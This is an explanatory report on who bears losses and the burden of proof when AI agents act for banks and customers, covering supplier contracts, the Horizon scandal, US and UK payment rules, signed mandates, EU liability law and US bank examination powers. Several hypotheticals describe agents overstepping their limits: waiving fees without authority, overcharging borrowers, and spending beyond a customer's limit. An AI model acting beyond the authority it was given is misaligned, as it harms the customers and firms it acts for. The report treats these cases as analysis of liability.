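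| Term | What it does | A common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | The supplier promises to cover specified losses, such as a claim that its model infringes copyright | It may exclude harm from the model's outputs |
| Liability cap | Limits what the supplier must pay, often by reference to its fees | The loss may be many times the fees |
| Notice of model changes | Gives the bank time to test a new version or delay using it | "Material" changes may be left to the supplier's judgement |
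| Duty to cooperate | Requires the supplier to preserve logs, provide staff and help with an investigation | Without a deadline, help may come too late |

Mayer Brown recommends writing the mandate of a supplier-run agent into the contract and requiring formal change control before anyone expands the agent's access or autonomy. For higher-risk uses, it suggests that the parties may limit the bank's remedies to material breaches of the agent's limits, while still requiring the supplier to report every action outside them. If an agent waives a £5 fee without authority, the bank has little to claim, but it could tell from forty such reports in a week that the control on fees was not working.

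Suppose a bank pays a supplier £400,000 a year, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. The supplier changes the model without the promised notice, and the agent begins to charge customers wrongly. The bank pays £2.2 million in refunds and compensation, spends £500,000 finding the affected customers and is fined £1 million. Its losses total £3.7 million, of which it recovers £400,000 from the supplier and bears the remaining £3.3 million itself.

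If the bank had negotiated a separate cap of £3 million for unannounced changes, it could have recovered the £2.7 million it spent on customers and the investigation. Whether it could also have recovered the fine is less certain. In *Safeway Stores v Twigger* (2010), the English Court of Appeal refused to let a supermarket company recover a competition penalty from the directors and employees whom the company blamed for the breach. A court might also refuse to enforce a supplier's promise to reimburse a regulatory fine.

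The bank keeps its duty even if the supplier pays for everything. The contract binds the two companies, but the customers are not parties to it and the regulator's powers come from legislation. Under the FCA's outsourcing rules, a firm that outsources an important function remains fully responsible for its regulatory obligations, and its senior managers cannot delegate their own responsibility. The bank must still find the customers, refund them and fix the fault before it knows whether the supplier will pay. It has the same obligations if the supplier goes bankrupt and the indemnity is lost.

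Sometimes the bank has no contract with the company behind an agent. A customer might use a technology firm's agent to instruct the bank, and the agent might send the money to the wrong person. Freshfields reports that Mills warned that a firm that cannot allocate responsibility for such losses is likely to demand human confirmation at every step. That would protect the bank but remove much of the reason for using an agent.

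### The suppliers' case for a limit

Suppliers have good reasons to resist unlimited liability. One faulty model update can affect all their customers at once. A supplier with 300 client banks, each paying £400,000 a year, earns £120 million a year from them. If an update cost every bank the same £2.7 million, excluding fines, the claims would total £810 million, nearly seven years of that revenue. Unlimited liability would give banks little protection if the claims bankrupted the supplier. Insurers also find such losses hard to cover because the claims would arrive together. Small suppliers might leave the market, making banks more dependent on the few that remained.

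A supplier also lacks control over much of what makes an agent dangerous, because the bank chooses the agent's task, instructions, data and permissions. In the invoice fraud, the supplier could fairly object to paying for losses made possible by access the bank had granted.

Jaywing, a risk consultancy, makes the opposite complaint about the UK's approach, which it says leaves lenders liable for third-party AI they cannot fully audit or control. The two complaints can both be true because the bank and the supplier each control part of the system. A reasonable contract would make the bank bear losses from giving the AI excessive permissions or monitoring it poorly. The supplier would accept a higher cap on its liability for unannounced changes, known defects it did not disclose, and security failures on its own systems.

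Some losses would still fit neither category. For example, a forged email might deceive a model that was well tested, unchanged by the supplier, and acting within permissions that both companies had considered sensible. The contract has to assign that loss too, and under an ordinary cap on the supplier's liability, most of it would stay with the bank.

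## Who has to prove what happened

A contract that divides losses between a bank and its supplier works only if someone can prove what caused the loss. If nobody can, the result depends on the burden of proof, the rule that determines who loses when a fact cannot be proved. This rule matters a great deal in disputes about AI agents because the institution and its supplier usually hold nearly all the records.

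### Keeping evidence, handing it over and losing without it

A duty to keep evidence requires an institution to store its records for a certain time. A duty of disclosure requires it to give relevant records to an opponent, a court or a regulator. The burden of proof is separate from both. A bank that bears this burden can keep and hand over every record and still lose because the records do not settle the disputed fact.

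Suppose a customer says she did not make a £900 transfer. The bank's log shows that someone entered her password and a code sent to her phone. She had the phone with her that day but says she never saw the code. A thief could have intercepted it. A judge who has seen all the evidence thinks her version of events and the bank's are equally likely.

| | The bank must prove she authorised the transfer | She must prove she did not |
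|---|---|---|
| Did the bank keep the log? | Yes | Yes |
| Did it hand the log over? | Yes | Yes |
| How likely is it that she authorised the transfer? | 50% | 50% |
| Who bears the £900? | The bank | The customer |

In a civil case, the side with the burden of proof normally has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true. If the judge had thought it 70% likely that a thief made the transfer, the customer would have won whichever side had the burden.

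The burden of proof also affects which records exist. A bank has a reason to keep better logs if it has to prove authorisation, but it may benefit from poor logs if its customers have to disprove it. Courts can draw an adverse inference against a party that destroys or withholds evidence, but only if they learn that the evidence existed.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon was accounting software, not AI, but it is Britain's clearest example of what happens when people have to disprove a computer record without access to the evidence. The Post Office introduced Horizon, which Fujitsu ran, in 1999 in branches managed by self-employed subpostmasters. When the system showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts, the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster cover it. The Post Office and others prosecuted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data.

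Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, called it impractical. The courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. Prosecutors still had to prove guilt, but they had to prove that the computer was reliable only if the defendant first produced some evidence of a fault.

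There is a reasonable case for presuming that a computer system worked correctly, since few trials would benefit from an engineer's testimony about every bank statement or phone bill. But a defendant may have no evidence of a fault because the other side has not looked for one, or has not disclosed what it found. Large systems also contain faults that affect very few transactions. A system that handles five million transactions a day and gets one in a million wrong is very reliable on average, but its errors still affect five people a day.

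The Post Office brought a civil case against Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, over a shortfall of about £26,000. In 2007, the High Court held that Castleton had the burden of proving that the accounts he had signed were wrong. He had no lawyer and could not prove it. The court ordered him to pay the shortfall and the Post Office's costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

The best evidence was in Fujitsu's audit data, which recorded in detail what happened at each branch's terminals. Subpostmasters could not retrieve this data themselves. The Post Office could request it, but its contract with Fujitsu covered only a limited number of requests, in later years 720 a year for about 11,500 branches, and further requests cost extra. This gave the Post Office a financial reason not to ask for the data. It sometimes pursued people without obtaining it, and the subpostmasters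 lost without that evidence.

The position changed when more than 500 claimants sued together. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust and that the version introduced in 2010 still had many faults. Bugs had caused false shortfalls, and Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office's expert had calculated that bugs were too rare to explain most of the claimed shortfalls, but the judge rejected his calculations. The claimants also needed Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office at first resisted disclosing, partly on the ground that Fujitsu controlled it.

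In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because of the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose evidence. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024.

The presumption still applied after the convictions were overturned. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether to change it for criminal cases. The ministry distinguished evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, from material that a device records, such as a text message. With that distinction, courts would not have to debate the reliability of every phone. The call for evidence closed in April 2025 and did not itself change the law. Changing it would take a new statute or a ruling by a senior court.

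A presumption that the machine "worked properly" would be even less useful when the machine is an AI agent. The agent in the invoice fraud ran without a technical fault, so a court could be certain that the system had worked and still not know whether anyone had authorised the edit to the register.

The Fujitsu contract shows why buyers of AI should agree on access to records in advance. If a bank's AI agent makes 6,000 payments a day and the supplier charges for each record it retrieves, the bank's contract should make records needed for a dispute free and unlimited, and allow the bank to share them with the customer.

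### The presumption the UK dropped for senior managers

The UK once planned to put the burden of proof on senior bankers. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained that senior executives had escaped responsibility by pointing to collective decisions and their own ignorance. Parliament responded in 2013 with a presumption of responsibility, under which a senior manager would be guilty of misconduct if the bank broke a rule in their area, unless they satisfied the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

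The Treasury announced in October 2015 that it would drop the presumption, which was due to take effect in March 2016. The duty of responsibility that replaced it leaves the burden of proof with the regulator.

Suppose an AI agent overcharges 3,000 borrowers over two months. The manager says she questioned the monitoring reports every week, but no minutes of those meetings survive and her colleagues cannot remember whether she did. She would probably have lost the case under the dropped presumption because the minutes are missing, but under the present rule their absence mainly makes it harder for the regulator to prove its case.

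Supporters of the presumption argued that managers know best what they did and can make sure there is evidence of it. They also thought managers would supervise more carefully if missing records counted against them. Opponents objected that it treated people as guilty until they proved their innocence, might breach their right to a fair hearing, and could drive good candidates away from senior jobs. It might also have encouraged managers to spend their time collecting documents to defend themselves. The government was extending the regime to the whole financial sector, including small firms, which made the objection about cost more pressing.

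Andrew Bailey, who then led the PRA, said the change made little difference to the substance of the regime. He was probably right about managers with thorough records, since the outcome would depend on those records under either rule. The change matters when records are sparse, and AI may make such cases more common if managers approve tools whose monitoring data stays with a supplier.

The present rule, which puts the burden of proof on the regulator, seems right for personal penalties. A wrongful ban can end a career, and the regulator, unlike Castleton, has legal powers to demand documents before it brings a case. Those reasons are much weaker when a customer wants £900 back from a bank, so the law can sensibly put the burden on the bank in that dispute.

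### When a customer's own agent pays

Banks also receive instructions from agents they did not deploy. A customer might tell her personal AI agent to book a flight for no more than $400, find that it spent $1,400, and tell her bank that she never agreed to the charge.

For US consumer accounts, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires the bank to prove that a disputed electronic transfer was authorised. Bits about Money's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes* describes the procedure under Regulation E, which implements the Act. The bank must investigate within strict time limits and generally credit the customer provisionally if the investigation takes longer. Because the bank runs the investigation, it judges a claim it may have to pay. A customer usually bears no more than $50 of an unauthorised transfer if they report it promptly and no more than $500 if they report it later,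 although a long delay can cost more. The bank cannot override these liability limits by contract, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*.

The customer with the $1,400 flight would still probably lose against her bank because of how the regulation defines "unauthorized". The Code of Federal Regulations' *12 C.F.R. Part 205*, an older numbering of Regulation E, defines an unauthorized transfer as one made by someone else who lacked actual authority and from which the consumer received no benefit. It excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave an access device, such as a card or password, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. The official commentary, *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, applies this exclusion to family members and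 co-workers. For example, a consumer who lends her brother her card for groceries is liable if he uses it to buy a television.

An AI agent is not a person in this sense, but that may not help the customer. A court could treat the agent as her tool, in which case she made the transfer herself. Or it could treat the company that runs the agent as the person who received the access device. Either way, the bank could meet its burden of proof by showing that she supplied the credentials, without proving that she wanted a $1,400 flight.

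*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, calls disputes between users and their banks largely settled, because users who hand over credentials are responsible for what follows unless they told the bank they had revoked the permission or the bank breached its own security procedures. Goodwin sees more risk in disputes between users and the platforms that run the agents.

But the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, considers it uncertain how these rules apply to agent payments. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, warns that banks may end up paying for agents' mistakes, because Regulation E also requires them to correct "incorrect" transfers. That argument is stronger when the bank made the mistake. If the agent asked for $1,400 and the bank sent $1,400, it is hard to call the transfer incorrect.

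Goodwin's reading is the better account of the existing text, but the text assumes that a consumer can judge whom to trust with her card. That is easier with a brother than with an AI model that may have changed last week. The rule would also give a platform little reason to keep evidence of what the customer asked for, unless she sued the platform as well. That could change for platforms that issue their own means of payment. The *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, explain that "financial institution" includes anyone who issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers. An AI company that gave customers a wallet on those terms could bear the same burden of proof as a bank.

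### How the UK rules differ

In the UK, regulation 75 of the Payment Services Regulations 2017, *Evidence on authentication and execution of payment transactions* (2023), applies when a customer denies authorising a payment. The provider must prove that it authenticated and accurately recorded the payment, and that no technical breakdown or other deficiency in its service affected it. The burden of proof is therefore on the bank, whereas the subpostmasters had to show that the computer was wrong. Under the regulation, a record of someone using a card or password does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment.

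If the customer paid through a payment initiation service, a regulated company that instructs banks on customers' behalf, that company has to prove what happened in its part of the transaction. An AI platform regulated as a payment initiation service would share this burden, but one that merely logged in with the customer's password would not, even if it held the only record of what she had asked for.

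These protections are for consumers, very small businesses and charities. A larger company can agree with its bank to give them up, so a manufacturer whose payments agent goes wrong may bear the burden of proof under its account terms.

A UK court would first ask whether the customer consented to the payment. She must give consent in the form agreed with the bank, and she can consent to a series of payments in advance. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026), says three sets of provisions interact: those on consent, those that require customers to follow the bank's terms, and those that allocate losses from unauthorised payments. He points out that nobody can allocate the loss until they know whether the agent exceeded its authority. A bank could argue that the customer consented to whatever the agent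 did, or that she was grossly negligent to give it her password. If either argument succeeded, she could bear the whole loss.

The likely results for a consumer in each country are roughly these:

| What happened | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke a spending limit that only the agent knew about | The customer probably bears the loss, because she supplied the access | Unsettled; it depends on what form of consent she had agreed with the bank |
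| The agent broke a limit that the bank had agreed to enforce | She has a good claim that the bank made an error | She has a good claim that she did not consent |
| The agent paid after she had told the bank to cut it off | Unauthorised; the bank bears the loss | Unauthorised; the bank bears the loss |
| A thief stole the agent's access and paid himself | Unauthorised; her share is limited if she reports it in time | Unauthorised; the bank refunds her unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence |

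The results are clearest when the bank knew about the limit or the cancellation. Customers would therefore be safer giving an agent a payment credential whose restrictions the bank enforces than giving it a password and an instruction.

To authenticate a payment, UK rules generally require two independent checks, such as a password and a fingerprint, and the payer must know the amount and the payee. The Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* asks whether the bank is checking the consumer's identity or the agent's delegated authority when an agent pays. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) suggests issuing the agent a token, limited in time and scope, that confirms the customer passed earlier checks. The token would help the bank prove that the customer had approved the agent, but it would be weaker proof that she had approved a particular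 purchase, such as a flight.

Fraud that deceives only the agent is harder still to resolve. When a fraudster tricks a UK consumer into sending money, her bank must usually refund her, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. Freshfields thinks regulators might treat agent payments similarly. On a £4,000 loss, each firm would then pay £2,000, and nobody would need to prove what the agent had understood. But the firms would be paying for mistakes by agents they had neither chosen nor tested, and could respond by refusing all payments from agents.

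### The FCA's statement of November 2026

In a statement on 24 November, the FCA asked banks to consider that possibility. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. It named no companies but coincided with the UK launch of Muse, Meta's personal agent, according to CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog*.

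The Paypers reports that firms should prepare for customers who send AI agents to deal with them. Firms need to work out how to recognise an agent, what consents exist, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a wallet it controls, and what liabilities would follow.

A bank that answers those questions in advance will have most of what it needs to prove authorisation. But the FCA's statement leaves the answers to each bank and cannot amend regulation 75. A bank that accepts agents' payments without recording the customer's consent risks being unable to meet its burden of proof. The FCA also told consumers to find out what protections "if any" they have when they use an agent. This is sensible advice, but it is hard to follow while lawyers disagree about the answer.

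In *Modernising payment services regulation*, a consultation that opened in July 2026, HM Treasury acknowledges that the existing regulations may not fully accommodate AI agents. It asks whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating.

Bailey, now governor of the Bank of England, told a City audience that month that a human agent who exceeds their principal's authority can become responsible for the excess, but software cannot because it has no legal personality. The law could instead treat the software as the principal's tool and make the principal liable for everything it does. Bailey noted that this would remove the argument about where the agent's authority ended. The bank would need to prove only that the payment came from the customer's agent. This might be acceptable for a company with a compliance department, but a consumer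 who asked for a $400 flight would bear the loss even if they could prove that the agent had exceeded their instructions.

### What a signed mandate proves

Payment companies are trying to supply the missing proof with signed mandates, which are customer instructions to the agent with a digital signature that others can check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses three kinds. For purchases the agent will make while the customer is away, an intent mandate records what she wants and the limits. A cart mandate records the exact goods and price. A payment mandate passes transaction information to the card network and the bank. Mastercard has a similar signed record of intent and ties payment tokens to a particular agent. Visa's protocol uses signatures to help merchants recognise agents.

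Suppose a customer tells her agent to buy black running shoes in size 42 for less than £120. The agent turns this into an intent mandate, which she signs on her phone. The agent then finds a pair for £115, and the shop, the card network and the bank can each check that the signature is valid and the price is under the limit. If she later denies authorising any purchase, the mandate is good evidence that she did. It would also be good evidence that the agent had exceeded her limit if it had paid £150.

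But the shoes that arrive are black golf shoes. Whether the mandate helps her depends on what the agent wrote in it. If the signed text says "black sports shoes", the purchase matches the mandate but not her request, and she may have signed without noticing the difference. The platform might still have her original message, but it is also the company she would blame.

A signature also proves only that someone used the key. A thief with the customer's unlocked phone could have signed, or a fraudster could have persuaded the customer to sign a much wider mandate for the agent than she needed. Stephen T, a fraud specialist who responded to the FSB's consultation as an individual, calls the second case manipulated-authorisation fraud. He expects it to become the equivalent, for payments made by agents, of the scams that now trick people into sending money. Because the mandate would be genuine,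 it would be harder to dispute than a forged one.

He also regards signed mandates as useful evidence but not enough on their own. For the shoe purchase, the file would also need the customer's words, the shop's order and the bank's payment record, so that the evidence does not all come from the agent's platform. The bank should also check that she has not cancelled the mandate.

Chains of agents require more evidence. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that checking whether a person or account was authorised is no longer enough, because every economically material step must stay within the principal's mandate. For example, a shopping agent might pay a second agent £3 to search for discounts. The customer's signature on the mandate to buy shoes does not show that she agreed to the £3 payment, and she may not even know the second agent exists.

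Consumers seem wary of letting AI buy things for them. In a survey cited by UK regulators, 66% trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). Better evidence of what the AI did might increase that trust, although most customers would probably care more about getting a refund than about how good the evidence is.

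### The European Union's presumptions, and the losses they leave out

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to ease the burden of proof for people harmed by AI. It would have applied to claims based on fault. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, and presumed that the company had breached its duty of care if it refused. If the claimant proved fault, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault caused the AI's output.

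Each country's own law would still have determined which losses a claimant could recover, so these presumptions could have helped some people whose only loss was financial. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. Industry groups had argued that the directive duplicated other rules. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, opposed the withdrawal and warned that victims would face different rules in each country.

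The revised Product Liability Directive remains in place and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker of a defective product is liable even if it was not at fault, but the claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

Two parts of the directive make that easier. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume that the product was defective if:

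- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use.

If the case is so technically complex that proof would still be excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut each presumption. These rules come close to giving claimants what the subpostmasters lacked, because a company that withholds its logs weakens its own case.

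These rules would not have helped the subpostmasters much, and they do little for banking or procurement. Only natural persons can claim for their own damage, and the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for them. Under its recitals, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability.

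| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A bank's payments agent sends £48,000 to a fraudster | No; the bank is a company and its loss is purely financial |
| A lending model wrongly refuses a borrower, who pays more elsewhere | No; the loss is purely financial |
| An AI tool wrongly rejects a company's bid | No; the bidder is a company and lost only profit |
| A personal finance agent destroys a customer's family photographs | Yes, if a defect in the agent caused it |
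| A wrongful refusal of credit causes a medically recognised depression | Possibly, but the borrower would have to link the illness to a defect |

A bank that only uses an agent is not usually its maker, but it can become the maker by developing the agent itself or putting its own name on it. A bank that offers customers an assistant under its own name should therefore ask its supplier who would answer a claim for the photographs.

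For financial losses, people in the EU have to rely on other laws, some of which already shift the burden of proof. EU payments law, from which the UK derived regulation 75, requires the provider to prove that it authenticated a disputed payment. If a rejected borrower establishes facts that suggest race or sex discrimination, the lender has to prove that it did not discriminate. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company whose breach of the rules harms someone must pay compensation unless it proves that it was not responsible for the event that caused the harm.

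The Commission has since proposed a Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, which would cover consumer contracts that AI agents conclude. According to Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, the act would require control settings for consumers and disclosure of conflicts of interest, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it. In the meantime, a customer whose agent buys the wrong flight will have to rely on the payment rules, her contract with the platform and whatever record either company has kept of her request.

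## What bank regulators may examine, and where their reach stops

A bank regulator can demand a bank's records at any time, even if nobody has complained, whereas a customer who sues the bank may wait months for them. The regulator's power is nearly complete inside the bank. It is weaker over a cloud company that hosts the bank's AI agent, and weaker still over the company that built the model, which may never have dealt with the bank.

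### Inside an American bank

Section 481 of Title 12 of the US Code lets OCC examiners make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) have similar powers over the banks they supervise. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime. Regulators must normally examine each bank on site every 12 months, or every 18 months if it is small and sound.

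Bank regulators can do this without a law about AI. The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) attributes their authority to "visitorial powers", an old legal term for the right to inspect a corporation's affairs. It also cites a 1951 manual with instructions for examiners to list matters requiring attention. An examiner investigating the invoice fraud could read the agent's mandate and logs, test its login and question the manager who approved the payment.

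Examiners have begun to use these powers on AI, according to two news reports that rely on unnamed sources. The Standard's *U.S. bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening, and were also asking about subcontractors and kill switches. By October, federal examiners wanted to know whether banks could track and audit an AI agent's decisions and whether they used Chinese-developed technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

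*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use for AI. A bank that says it uses no AI may still have to produce its software and vendor inventories and its records of recent platform changes. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* explains that a vendor may have added AI in a routine update without the bank noticing.

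### The Bank Service Company Act

Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank has another company perform a covered service, "by contract or otherwise", the bank's regulator may examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. Covered services include clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar functions. The bank must tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days.

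Regulators have used the Act mainly to examine the companies that process banks' transactions, but they have also visited cloud companies. In 2019, The Wall Street Journal reported that examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond had gone to an Amazon facility in Virginia. Amazon let them read certain documents on its laptops but not take anything away. The power to examine a supplier's work evidently left room for dispute over what examiners could take with them.

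It is less clear whether the Act covers a model developer whose product the bank uses through a cloud company. The answer depends largely on who runs the model.

| How the bank gets the model | What the developer does afterwards | Case for examining the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the developer's own service | Processes each of the bank's requests | Strong, if the agent does covered work |
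| From a cloud company that passes requests to the developer | Processes each request, without a contract with the bank | Arguable |
| From a cloud company that runs its own copy | Supplies new versions | Weak, though the cloud company's work is covered |
| As a free download that the bank runs itself | Nothing for this bank | Very weak |

The argument for coverage starts with the Act's phrase "by contract or otherwise", which suggests that the bank need not have a direct contract with the company doing the work. Matching an invoice to a purchase order is bookkeeping, whether a clerk or a model does it. The Act would also be easy to avoid if adding a cloud company to the chain were enough to escape examination.

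However, a general-purpose model is arguably only an ingredient in the service. A processor chip also helps calculate a bank's interest payments, but nobody thinks the Act lets examiners inspect the chip factory. The developer trained the model before this bank used it, and did so for thousands of other customers as well. The Act also lets regulators examine only the *performance* of a service, not everything the company does.

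No court appears to have settled the question. A regulator could not count on winning merely because its reading of the Act was reasonable, since the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference to agencies in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The Act is probably best read to cover running a model for a bank's bookkeeping, whoever runs it, but not the original training or unreleased models. It is less clear whether the Act covers a record of a change made while the bank was using the service. A regulator would have a stronger claim to that record if the developer was running the model than if it had only sent the cloud company a new version.

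The American Bankers Association called for an additional regulatory layer to oversee AI vendors, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA seeks industry-focused approach to AI policy* (2023). Banks would benefit from sharing the burden, but the request also suggests that they did not consider the existing Act sufficient. Two years later, the association wanted examiners trained to look at models' inputs, outputs and outcomes instead of their code, as ABA Banking Journal's *ABA offers policy recommendations for proposed AI ‘action plan’* (2025) reports. That is sensible for most purposes, but when outputs change overnight and the bank's inputs have not, the examiner needs to know what the supplier changed.

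The National Credit Union Administration, the federal regulator of credit unions, lacks the power bank regulators have to examine technology suppliers. GAO has repeatedly recommended that Congress grant it that power.

### What changed in April 2026

SR 11-7, issued in 2011, was the main US text on how banks should control their models until the three federal bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new text is in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, adopts it for national banks. The OCC also withdrew its examiner handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

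The new guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps the central idea of effective challenge, in which competent people independent of a model's developers examine the model critically and have enough standing to get it changed. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving", and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

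The guidance can therefore cover some parts of a payment system and not others. It covers a statistical model that scores each payment for fraud. It does not cover the AI agent that reads the invoice, because it excludes agentic AI, or the control program that checks the £50,000 limit, because that program only follows rules. The agencies still expect a bank to use its own risk management to determine suitable controls for whatever the guidance omits.

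The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank buying a model from a supplier may not receive the code, data or methodology it would have for its own model. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, the bank should still understand the model's design and development data, validate the model and monitor its results. This would also be good practice for AI agents, although the guidance does not require it.

The regulators' guidance on model management does not strictly require anything. Departing from it "will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote preserves the regulators' power to act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. For example, a bank that never validates a lending model has not broken the guidance, but it may have broken the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if the model then discriminates.

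An opinion article in American Banker supports removing a framework that did not fit language models but objects to the lack of a replacement, because examiners will still ask how a bank tests its AI. It also notes that GAO had found the 2011 guidance to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. The document had worked like a rule even though it was called guidance, and banks have some reason to wonder whether its successor will be different.

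In April the OCC promised that the agencies would "in the near future" publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The request was still only planned in June and does not appear to have been published by early December. The OCC's November framework for examiners filled part of the gap for the banks the agency supervises, but it did not give the public the promised chance to comment.

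In September the agencies also proposed looser guidance on risk from suppliers and other third parties. It would replace the 2023 text, which they think banks had applied too uniformly. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that a bank could accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical or alternatives are limited, and that departing from the final guidance would not in itself trigger supervisory action. A bank that cannot persuade a large model developer to grant audit rights might rely on that passage. Comments closed on 16 November.

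### A higher bar for criticism

US regulators can still examine almost everything in a bank, but they have limited what examiners can make the bank do about what they find. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) summarises the rule that the OCC and FDIC issued jointly on 27 August. The Federal Reserve did not join that rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). The Federal Reserve's standards are in Guynn and Williams's memo to supervisory staff, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026).

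| Action | OCC and FDIC test | Federal Reserve test |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation, which the bank may ignore | A weakness too small for a formal finding | The same |
| Matter requiring attention (MRA), based on financial risk | Imprudent, and material financial harm "could reasonably be expected" | A significant probability of significant financial harm |
| Enforcement action for an unsafe practice | Imprudent, and material financial harm is "likely" | An "abnormal probability of abnormal harm" |

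Past harm can also meet these tests if it is serious enough. The OCC and FDIC count losses or damage to a bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk, and a material risk of loss to the federal deposit insurance fund. Damage to reputation alone does not count. The agencies declined to define "likely" or "material" numerically, leaving both to examiners' judgement based on objective facts.

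Suppose a bank that earns $2 billion a year loses $48,000, about 0.002% of its annual earnings, because its invoice agent could edit the supplier register. If a fraudster took the agent's full daily limit of $400,000 for ten working days, the bank would lose $4 million, or 0.2% of annual earnings. An examiner would struggle to call either sum material and might be able to make only an observation. But the rule lowers the threshold for riskier or more complex banks, and it lets examiners assess harm to a single business line.

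The other ground for an MRA is a violation of a banking law, and the OCC and FDIC intend to act on one only if it is substantive, for example because it forms part of a pattern or has more than a minimal effect on customers. An agent's repeated mishandling of consumers' disputed payments could qualify, but a violation that lost only the bank's own money might not. The new definition of an unsafe practice does not cover individual executives or employees, because a person can behave very badly at a large bank without endangering its finances.

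The Federal Reserve has changed how it opens and closes findings. According to Guynn and Williams, examiners should usually rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that a problem is fixed, and should not wait to see whether the fix lasts. If it fails, they can issue a new finding. This may work when the problem is a missing policy, but it suits AI agents poorly, because an agent's repaired behaviour could fail again when the supplier releases another model. More helpfully, a bank that finds its own fault and promptly starts fixing it will normally receive only an observation, which gives banks a reason to look for faults.

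The Federal Reserve's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), the current version, dates from 24 September. Under a review that began in February, staff will also downgrade or close old findings that do not meet the new standard, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*.

### The regulators' reasons and Senator Warren's objection

The OCC and FDIC argue that examiners and banks spent too much effort on policies, processes and documents, and too little on the risks that make banks fail. They cite Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, and say the new standard would have allowed examiners to issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) in 2022 over the bank's exposure to rising interest rates. They also want banks in different places to face the same test and to know the basis for any criticism.

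The agencies received 36 comments on the proposal, and some commenters objected that weak procedures are often an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that the commenters had not demonstrated this link and that it did not match supervisory experience. The disagreement matters for AI agents because a missing mandate or an incomplete log is only a documentation problem until money is lost.

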